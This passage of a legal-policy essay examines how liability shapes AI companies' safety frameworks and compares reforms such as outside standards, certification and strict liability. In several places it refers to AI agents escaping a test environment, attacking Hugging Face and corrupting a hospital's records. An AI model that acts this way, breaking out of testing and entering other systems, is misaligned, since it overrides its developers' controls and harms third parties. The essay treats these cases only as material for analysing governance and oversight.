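The company's expected liability also depends on the victims' chance of winning. Suppose they always win if the framework promised exactly what the company failed to do, but win only 30% of the time if the framework is vague. The company's expected liability is then the full $10 million a year with the specific promise and $3 million with the vague one. It can therefore save $7 million a year by weakening the promise, without becoming any safer.

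Now suppose courts judge the company by an outside benchmark, such as an industry standard, and victims win 80% of the time whatever the company has written. The company's expected liability is $8 million with either wording, so it gains nothing by being vague.

Liability is also supposed to make companies more careful. If the company halved its chance of a lapse to 5%, it would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year. Its own saving would be half of its expected liability:

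| What the court uses as a benchmark | Victims' chance of winning | Expected liability | Saving from halving lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own strong promise | 100% | $10 million | $5 million |
| The company's own weak promise | 30% | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| An outside benchmark | 80% | $8 million | $4 million |

Suppose halving the lapses costs $3 million a year. This is worth doing because it prevents more harm than it costs. A company with a strong promise would do it, and so would one that courts judge by the outside benchmark. A company with a weak promise would not, because it would spend $3 million to save $1.5 million.

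The strong promise therefore gives the best incentive to take care, but the company chooses its wording first. With the strong promise, it would spend $3 million on the precaution and still expect $5 million of liability, for a total of $8 million. With the weak promise, it would skip the precaution and expect $3 million of liability. It will choose the strong promise only if customers, staff, insurers and regulators make it worth at least $5 million a year.

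A specific framework can also help the company defend itself in court. Suppose there is a further 1% chance each year of an equally costly accident that happens even though the company kept its promises. Victims might win 30% of the time against a company with a vague framework, but only 10% of the time against one that can prove it followed a specific procedure. The specific framework then saves the company an average of $1 million a year (0.01 × 0.20 × $500 million), which covers only a fifth of the $5 million.

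Under New York's rule, breaking an internal rule that demands more than ordinary care is no evidence of negligence, so the promise would no longer add to the company's liability. But if victims then won 30% of the time whichever wording the company used, halving its lapses would save it only $1.5 million, which would give it little reason to be careful. A judge should not apply New York's rule to this precaution, because omitting it is negligent under Learned Hand's formula, but the company could argue that the precaution went beyond ordinary care.

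All the percentages are invented, and the gap between 100% and 30% is probably too wide. Victims of a company with a vague framework can still use its emails and its competitors' practices as evidence, and victims of a company with a strong promise still have to prove causation. If their chances of winning were 50% and 70% respectively, the promise would cost the company $2 million, and the revenue from good customers might easily exceed that.

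### When judges accept a procedure as proof

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, but neither it nor the related statutes required employers to adopt any particular structure. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) examined how judges treated these structures in a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. The researchers use the term legal endogeneity for the process in which companies develop their own idea of compliance and courts gradually adopt it.

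In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same opinions to find out which side won. Trained law students coded how the judges had treated 45 kinds of structure. They recorded deference only if a judge relied on a structure without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) is an extreme example of deference. The employer's policy required an employee to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged this defect but reasoned that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

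Judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. The employee's odds of winning anything were about two thirds lower for each structure to which a judge deferred, controlling for other features of the case. The odds fell only slightly more when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate.

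The study cannot establish that deference caused employers to win, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might have cited its grievance procedure to justify the ruling. But the pattern persisted when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge. It was also strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

This evidence suggests that an AI company may gain by writing more about its organization. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the judge had to rule on something unobservable, such as an employer's motive. An AI company's internal organization is also hard for outsiders to observe, so a judge who knows little about AI may be impressed by a safety committee, a responsible officer and quarterly reports. California's legislature has already borrowed from the companies by describing their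 frameworks as industry best practice.

The comparison with employment has limits. In a discrimination case, the parties often dispute whether any wrong took place, whereas everyone agrees that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A state attorney general also has far more power than a dismissed employee. The danger of deference is therefore greatest in private suits where the link between the company's organization and the harm is unclear, such as those over a chatbot's effect on one user.

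### Compliance for show

Deference to compliance structures can do harm when the structures don't work. Krawiec argues that a company can easily copy the visible features of an effective compliance programme, and that courts and regulators struggle to tell whether a programme works. The law may then deter too little misconduct and push honest companies to buy expensive programmes that achieve nothing.

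Krawiec found only three large studies that tested programmes of the kind the American sentencing guidelines recommend, and none found that the programmes deterred lawbreaking. One covered actions by four federal agencies against 485 corporations from 1973 to 1980 and found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations. Another, on workplace safety, found that companies with more of the recommended structures had more wilful and repeated violations. The researchers suspected that companies used the structures to hide managers' involvement or to reduce liability. Alternatively, companies may have adopted more structures because regulators had caught them committing violations.

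These results are weaker evidence against AI governance provisions than they first appear. The workplace safety study tested every recommended feature except appointing a specific person to run the programme, so it cannot show whether a safety officer is useful. Nor can anyone test directly whether an ethics code has made employees more honest, in the way that an engineer can test whether an environment is closed. In interviews with 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, people could not name a specific time their company's code had changed what they did.

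Krawiec also describes how liability changed what companies were willing to put on record. At a meeting on fair hiring and promotion, a consultant asked managers at Lucky Stores, a supermarket chain, for examples of gender stereotypes. In 1992 a federal court admitted evidence of what they said. Lawyers have since advised companies to stop managers discussing prejudices in training sessions, and to write training materials "with an eye toward possible discovery in litigation".

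AI companies could easily do the same with their internal risk assessments. An engineer's frank note that a test environment might leak helps colleagues, but a future plaintiff could also use it. If lawyers discouraged such notes, the company would know less about its own dangers, which would be worse for safety than a vague public framework.

### Twenty-five years of privacy policies

Privacy policies resemble the frameworks that companies publish under SB 53. The law often requires a company to have a privacy policy, but the company chooses the wording, and regulators can punish it for false statements.

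*Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) analysed 56,416 English-language policies from 1996 to 2021. Their average length grew from 1,146 words in 2000 to 4,191 in March 2021. The share of sentences containing at least one obfuscating word, such as "mainly" or "significant", rose steadily to 72% in 2021. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) also found that policies grew longer in a different sample, from a median of 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019.

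Wagner's data give some indication of how new laws affected privacy policies. Between March and June 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, policies that added a mention of the regulation grew by 928 words on average, compared with 159 for the others. The number of obfuscating words also jumped, mainly because the policies were longer. The share of vague sentences continued its earlier rise. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018) summarizes an older study of 24 documents from nine healthcare websites. That study found that an American health privacy law had made the documents more descriptive but less clear.

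AI companies' privacy policies offer a closer comparison. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and identified 3,463 edits, including some to related documents. The edits include several of the predicted changes. The French company Mistral once wrote that it used "best practices" to filter out personal information, and later changed this to "good practices". Some developers replaced references to particular regulations with broader phrases. Companies also copied clauses from one another and adapted them.

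Other edits went in the opposite direction. After Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, OpenAI disclosed more about its use of personal data for training and gave users more control over it. The share of sentences with an obfuscating word fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025, although it stayed slightly above Wagner's figure for policies in general. Tao and colleagues conclude that product launches and regulators' actions were the main causes of the edits. They infer this from the timing of 18 events, so it is plausible but not proven.

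The privacy studies support the predictions of longer documents and copied text better than the prediction of vaguer wording. Counting obfuscating words is also a crude measure of vagueness, since a precise promise to report every "significant" change would count as vague. A company writes a privacy policy partly to get permission to use people's data, so its lawyers want a long list of possible uses, whereas a safety framework restricts the company, so its lawyers have more reason to cut text.

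### Clinical guidelines in malpractice cases

Medical associations and public bodies publish guidelines for treating particular conditions, and both sides use them in malpractice cases. *Clinical pathways get mixed results in court* (1997) describes a study of 259 malpractice claims, of which only 17 involved guidelines. The guidelines counted against the defendant in 12 of those claims and for the defendant in four. In a companion survey, 54% of malpractice lawyers had used national guidelines as evidence against defendants. The claims dated from 1990 to 1992, and 17 are too few to support firm conclusions. According to *Guidelines don't boost potential for litigation*, other researchers found that the two sides used guidelines equally.

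Some plaintiffs' lawyers believed that this use in court was changing the guidelines. KevinMD (2004), a medical blog, quoted a magazine report that these lawyers had accused the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists of writing guidelines to shield doctors from liability. The lawyers had an interest in saying so, but at least one court has shared their suspicion. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, the judges distrusted a set of guidelines because its authors had "moved away from disinterested scientific inquiry and into litigation policy". A company's safety framework may likewise be worth little as a defence if it was too obviously written for use in court.

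The American Law Institute's first restatement of malpractice law, approved in 2024, treats guidelines differently for doctors and patients. A doctor who followed an authoritative guideline may have enough evidence to defeat a negligence claim without calling an expert on that point. A patient whose doctor departed from a guideline generally needs an expert as well as the guideline. Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, object that this lets doctors use guidelines to defend themselves but doesn't let patients use them in the same way to prove negligence.

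*In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2025) replies that a doctor often has more than one reasonable option and that many guidelines describe ideal care instead of the minimum. In Hall's example, a public task force considers a mammogram every two years sufficient for women at ordinary risk, while the patient relies on a cancer charity that recommends one every year. A doctor who follows the task force has acted reasonably even though another respectable body disagrees.

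If courts treated safety frameworks this way, companies would have much less to fear from making ambitious promises. But the argument depends on who wrote the guideline. Members of Hall's task force may not have substantial conflicts of interest, while an AI company writes its framework for itself. The law also gives professional custom more weight in medicine than in ordinary negligence cases. The medical evidence is therefore a better guide to the effects of an independent industry standard than to those of one company's framework.

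### The predictions and the AI frameworks

The prediction that companies would publish separate documents fits the evidence best. Anthropic published its separate compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect, and that timing makes the new law the obvious cause.

Companies also now promise less in some important respects, most obviously since Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. They have added procedures and records, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports. The evidence on whether promises have become vaguer is mixed, since Anthropic made its testing rules more general but later added measurable goals in its Roadmap.

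The frameworks have converged only in their general structure. No court has yet ruled on a framework, so lawyers do not know which wording is safest to copy.

Companies also write vaguely when they face little legal risk. Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments of 2023 were often vague, although they carried no penalties of their own. The researchers had to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score the companies. The signatories ranged from model developers to companies that mostly did not develop models, and general wording probably made it easier for all of them to sign. Vague language in a framework is therefore weak evidence that lawyers feared a lawsuit.

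### Legal exposure or competition

Competition and liability could each lead a company to delete promises from its safety framework, but probably different ones. Competition makes a promise harder to keep, because rivals gain ground while a company pauses or spends money on security. Liability makes breaking a promise more expensive.

A company worried mainly about competition would cut the promises that burden it most, such as pausing training. If it were worried mainly about liability, it would also cut promises that are easy to keep but whose breach a plaintiff could easily prove, such as keeping an officer in post. Anthropic's revisions mostly fit a concern about competition. The company dropped its promise to pause but kept the officer and the quarterly updates to the board, and it later gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over external reviews. One exception is its decision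 to share unredacted Risk Reports with fewer employees. The earlier promise of wider sharing was easy to keep and easy to check, so cutting it fits a concern about liability, but Anthropic's stated concern about sensitive information is enough to explain the change.

The timing also fits competition better than legal risk as an explanation. Anthropic loosened its testing rules in October 2024 and its security standard in May 2025, before California passed SB 53 and before the lawsuits of 2026. Negligence and deception law already applied, so Anthropic faced some legal risk, but that risk had not recently changed.

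Anthropic's rewrite of February 24, 2026 is harder to interpret because it came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect and shortly after the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the act. But Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in a separate document, so the duty to follow its framework probably did not cover its promise to pause training. The penalties were also small. In the numerical example, a 10% chance of one $1 million penalty adds only $100,000 a year to the cost of a promise. A frontier company would lose far more by pausing training while its rivals continued.

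Anthropic did not list liability among its reasons for the rewrite, but a company has little incentive to disclose that its lawyers asked for a change. The promises it cut are better evidence of whether liability influenced the rewrite than the reasons it gave.

Competition and growing legal attention to frameworks may also have worked together. If nobody can enforce a promise, a company can leave it in place and quietly break it when it becomes too expensive to keep. Once a breach has legal consequences, the company has to keep the promise or remove it, and competition makes removal more attractive. On this view, competition explains why Anthropic no longer wanted to promise a pause, while the legal attention may have influenced when it said so and how openly.

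Fear of liability alone does not explain how OpenAI acted after the attack on Hugging Face. As investigations and lawsuits followed, it published more about its safeguards and asked California for stricter minimum rules. A company in that position needs to regain trust, and rules that also bind its rivals would reduce the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions. But one company's response to a public accident is weak evidence of how others would behave, and most of the evidence on revisions also comes from a single company, Anthropic.

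A better test will come when a court first relies on a framework to hold a company liable. If other companies then delete similar promises that are very easy to keep, such as naming a safety officer, liability will be the likely cause. If they keep those and continue to weaken only the promises that are hard to keep, competition will remain the better explanation.

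## Ways to enforce commitments without discouraging them

In many American courts, a frontier company that promises a precaution and then omits it is worse off than a rival that omits the same precaution and never mentioned it. Lawmakers could change this in several ways. A good reform would ensure that a company doesn't lose by promising more than its rivals. It must also keep careless companies liable, since abolishing liability altogether would meet the first requirement.

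### A minimum standard from outside

If a legislature, regulator or standards body set a minimum level of precaution for every frontier company, a court would measure each company against that minimum. It would admit the company's own framework only as evidence that a further precaution was feasible or that the company knew of a danger. In the earlier numerical example, expected liability under an outside benchmark like this was the same whether the company's promise was strong or weak.

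Companies would still have a reason to exceed the minimum. Courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. A jury could therefore find a company careless for ignoring a known danger, even if it met the minimum. Promising more would still carry a small disadvantage, because describing an extra precaution helps prove it was feasible. But a rival's framework can prove the same thing, so a company would gain little by staying silent.

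The main objection is that nobody has written a detailed standard for frontier AI that courts could readily adopt. The closest American attempt at a common minimum is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

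- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and ensure that it does not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the response

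The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company must form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

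The accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, but it could still matter in court. The frameworks' governance provisions have so far varied too much to support a claim of industry custom. If all six companies have a safety team, an auditor and a board committee by February 2027, however, a plaintiff could argue that a frontier developer without them has fallen below industry practice. These promises also pass the test, because each signatory's main rivals have made them too.

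The accord does less well on the content of the controls, because each company sets its own internal standards. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor who checks only whether the controls work as intended will more easily approve a company whose controls are meant to do very little. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and might benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does have this gap. Lawmakers could close it by requiring every auditor to use the same published criteria.

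Auditors may also lack adequate methods. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a serious problem for an auditor judging a model's dangerous abilities, but much less so for one checking whether anybody rechecks the test environments, who could usually find out by reading the task lists and questioning the staff.

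### Certification in return for protection

Lawmakers could also offer a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one based on certification. A government commission would license private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that chose to join, and audit them once a year.

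A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could also withdraw the protection for non-compliance, and the commission could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored violations.

Ball argues that, without such a system, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards, on whatever subjects happened to reach trial. Tort litigation is also expensive. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the compensation courts award, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which campaigns for this kind of certification. Andrew Freedman, one of Fathom's founders, has raised a related problem. In his example, reported by MeriTalk,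 a jury has to decide what a developer should have foreseen ten years earlier.

Ball's design passes the test for the claims it covers, because the law would punish dishonest promises more severely than ambitious ones. A certified company could promise more than its certifier required, fall short through ordinary carelessness and still be protected. If it had never intended to keep the promise, it could lose that protection under the exception for deceit.

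However, someone injured through a certified company's ordinary carelessness would get nothing from the company, and the criminal who misused the model may have no money. The vaccine programme pays victims from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, but Ball's outline includes no such fund. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, also object that a safe harbour based on light measures, such as transparency and outside verification, would be historically unusual. They expect it to greatly reduce companies' incentive to take precautions that the rules do not expressly require.

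Competition between certifiers could make this worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities could choose among credit rating agencies, so the agencies had a commercial reason to be lenient. Ball relies on the commission to revoke the licences of negligent certifiers, but the commission might not notice leniency until after an accident.

The objection is stronger if companies write the standards. Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, discussed letting companies or a standards body define the best practices that would earn protection. One reader asked why a group with a financial interest should have the final say on what counts as reasonable care, and thought a combination of public and private oversight looked much better.

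California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, shows how much the protection can vary. The law firm Pillsbury describes a version that gave certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, describes one that only presumed a certified developer had taken reasonable care, so a plaintiff could still win by proving it had not. A California Legislature analysis lists both the state's Chamber of Commerce and its Consumer Attorneys, who represent plaintiffs, as opponents of an earlier version.

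The presumption is fairer to victims because they could show a jury that a certified company had ignored a danger its certifier missed. But a broken promise would be obvious evidence against the presumption, so making ambitious promises would become risky again.

SB 813 stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to return with changes, including to the type of legal protection. The legislature passed the bill on August 30, 2026. It directs the state to set up a framework for qualifying and designating independent verification organizations, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that the bill became law on September 9.

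Other legislatures are considering the idea. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia ordered a study of it in April and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot. According to Fathom, a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would license competing verifiers and hold them and the AI companies to one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". A common standard would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient verifier.

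### Candid reviews and later repairs

A privilege is a right to keep certain evidence out of a lawsuit. American states give this protection to many hospital committee reviews of doctors' mistakes, because doctors might not speak frankly if a patient's lawyer could read the minutes. Under a similar privilege, an engineer at an AI company could warn in writing that a test environment might leak, and a future plaintiff could not use the warning as evidence.

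Courts have been reluctant to create such privileges for other industries. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews. It reasoned that companies have enough other reasons to conduct such reviews, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits.

A privilege would help a company that promises more self-examination than its rivals, because plaintiffs could not use the extra reviews against it. Plaintiffs could still use the published framework as evidence, so the privilege would not help with other promises.

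Privileges can also hide the best evidence of organizational fault, such as who received a warning and what they did about it. Some laws limit this. In American lawsuits over plane crashes, plaintiffs cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. Oregon's 1993 law on environmental audits withdraws the privilege if a company finds a violation and does not promptly begin to fix it. A privilege for AI companies could combine these limits. The company would have to hand over logs and records of who was assigned each task, but could withhold its analysis unless it had failed to act on what it found.

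In California, plaintiffs can't use safety improvements made after an accident as evidence of negligence. Most states and the federal courts have similar rules, and the federal one, Rule 407, also covers product defects. Plaintiffs can still use these improvements for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. A new promise in a safety framework would probably count as such an improvement, so a company could respond to an accident by promising more without strengthening the case of people it had already harmed.

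But the rule does not protect a promise made before the accident. If two companies have similar accidents, a jury may hear about a promise one company made beforehand, but usually not about one the other made afterward. Many courts also admit evidence of internal investigations, which they treat as separate from the repairs that resulted.

In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's rule against using later repairs as evidence of fault to strict product liability. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of an improvement out of one case. An AI company likewise has good reasons to close a leak quickly whatever the rules of evidence. The rule may have more effect on what the company is willing to write about the repair.

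### Explaining weaker promises in public

Lawmakers could leave companies free to choose their promises but require them to justify any weakening in public. SB 53 requires a justification for material changes but sets no standard for it. A stricter law could keep the old promise binding until the company published its reasons. It could also require the company to state which risk the old precaution addressed and how it would now deal with that risk.

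On its own, this design fails the test. A company would have to defend disbanding a day-and-night containment team only if it had promised one, so a cautious lawyer would advise against making the promise.

British corporate governance rules avoid discouraging commitments by starting from a common list. Since the 1990s, companies with a main listing in London have had to follow a code of good governance or explain why they depart from it. A similar code for frontier AI might list a safety officer, an outside audit and a recheck of test environments after every change. Each company would have to justify what it left out, so those that promised less would have more to explain.

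The explanations could be empty. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud studied 245 British companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that compliance with the code was rising, but that companies often gave standard, uninformative reasons for departing from it. A regulator with the power to reject poor explanations could improve them, although that would bring the design closer to a minimum standard set from outside.

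A specific explanation could also affect a lawsuit. If a company wrote that it had dropped a check because the check delayed tests, a jury would learn that the company understood the check and preferred speed. An explanation that another safeguard did the same job better would be a good defence if the company could show it was true.

### Strict liability

Strict liability ignores how careful a company was, so the wording of its framework has little effect on what it owes. In the numerical example, expected liability would be $10 million a year with either wording, and the company would save money by taking the worthwhile precaution.

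Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. They consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how common and socially valuable the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but note that courts hesitate to add activities to the list. Courts also usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this basis after it has sold a dangerous object.

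The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would have legislators settle the question. It covers general-purpose models that exceed the same computing threshold as in SB 53 and are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. Such harm means any of the following, in one event or over twelve months:

- at least 100 deaths
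- at least 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and a company could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted on its own. The bill would preserve existing claims, so negligence law would still govern smaller accidents, and a company's promises would still matter in those cases.

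Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued for strict liability at length. Weil and Arnold compare liability in general to a carbon price, because it charges companies for the risks they create and lets them find the cheapest way to reduce those risks. They say a tax on AI risk would be impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance, whereas a court can assess harm that has already happened. They think the case for liability is strongest for extreme risks and for harm to people who have no contract with the company.

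Ball's objection to liability for misuse is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the telephone, and fraud victims cannot sue the phone company. Ball argues that making AI developers pay for all misuse would be like charging them for "the negative externalities of civilization itself". The model bill partly addresses this by covering only catastrophes, but a developer with excellent safeguards would still have to pay if a terrorist got past them. The objection is much weaker when an agent escapes from a company's own test. More than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, Ball wrote that few would dispute OpenAI's liability if a model escaped during testing and began defrauding people. Strict liability for such escapes would therefore be easier to justify than strict liability for misuse.

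It would still not make a company pay more than it has. In a 2024 paper, Weil proposed punitive damages in smaller cases to account for catastrophes that no company could pay for. Suppose each test of a certain kind has a 1 in 100 chance of a minor accident. It also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion more than the company could pay. The expected loss that the company would escape is

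0.00001 × $1 trillion = $10 million per test.

A minor accident happens about once in 100 tests, so adding $1 billion to the damages each time would charge the company an average of $10 million per test. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a small error in that estimate could change the award by billions.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a more moderate approach. The injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The company can generally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time.

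A company's promises could still matter under the directive, because courts consider how the company presented its product when they decide what safety people could expect. A company that advertised unusually strong safeguards might have to meet a higher standard than a rival that advertised none, so the directive only partly avoids discouraging such promises.

### The hospital's case under each design

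In the hypothetical case, nobody was assigned to recheck the test environment, and an agent escaped and corrupted a hospital's records. Each design would have a different effect on the hospital's claim and on the company's willingness to promise a recheck.

| Design | Effect on the hospital's claim | Effect on the company's willingness to promise a recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Outside minimum that requires a recheck | Breach is easier to prove, whatever the company wrote | The promise adds almost no liability |
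| Ball's certification | None, because the agent escaped without any misuse by a customer | Little, because the safe harbour does not cover escapes |
| Privilege for self-review | The company can withhold its analysis but not its logs or task lists | Little, because the promise is still evidence |
| Common list with a duty to explain | The company's reason for omitting the recheck becomes evidence | Omitting it now requires a public reason |
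| Strict liability for escapes | The hospital has to prove only that the agent caused the damage | The wording no longer affects this claim |

The Future of Life Institute's bill would probably not cover the hospital, unless a court treated the loss of one hospital's records as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Product Liability Directive would not help either, because it compensates only individuals and the company had not yet put the agent on the market.

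The White House accord gives the hospital no claim. But a competent internal team or outside auditor asked to confirm that models could not enter other systems unexpectedly should have asked who rechecked the environment after a change. The company could then have assigned someone to recheck it before the agent escaped.
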